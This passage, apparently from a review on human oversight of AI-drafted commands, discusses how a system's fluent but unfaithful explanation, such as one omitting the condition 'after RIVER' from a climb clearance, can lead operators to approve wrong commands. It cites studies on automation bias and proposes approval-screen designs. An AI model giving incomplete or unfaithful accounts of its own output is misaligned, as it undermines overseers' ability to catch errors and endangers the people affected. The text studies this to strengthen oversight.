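### A fluent reason beside a command

Suppose a controller says "climb to FL350 after RIVER", and a system drafts the command "climb to FL350" for an operator to approve. The system shows the reason "The controller has cleared the aircraft to climb to flight level 350" beside the command. The reason is fluent and sounds complete, but it leaves out the condition "after RIVER". Park and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would miss this, even if asked to look for an error.

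Operators should not treat a fluent explanation as evidence that a system's command is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. It is better to check the command against information the system didn't write, such as the controller's original words or, for an industrial machine, a direct reading of the machine's current state.

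Operators who can't see important details of a case may approve a command whatever explanation the AI gives. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that one type of explanation, which gave a range of changes that would have altered the decision, made people rely on an AI more than no explanation did. This happened only when they could see all the details of the case. When the researchers hid important details, people in every group, including those given no explanation, relied on the AI in most scenarios.

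The approval screen could help by showing a reason to reject the command as well as a reason to approve it, as in Palod and colleagues' most promising format. It could also list every slot, including "condition: none", giving the operator a specific statement to compare with the original instruction. Neither idea has direct support from tests with operators, since most participants in these experiments were online volunteers with no machine to control.

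Even a well-designed screen can't show whether the stated reason caused the decision. Kenny and colleagues' driver could find out by moving the car and trying again, but an operator can't experiment with a live command to an aircraft. Developers would have to test this before installing the system and again whenever they retrain it.
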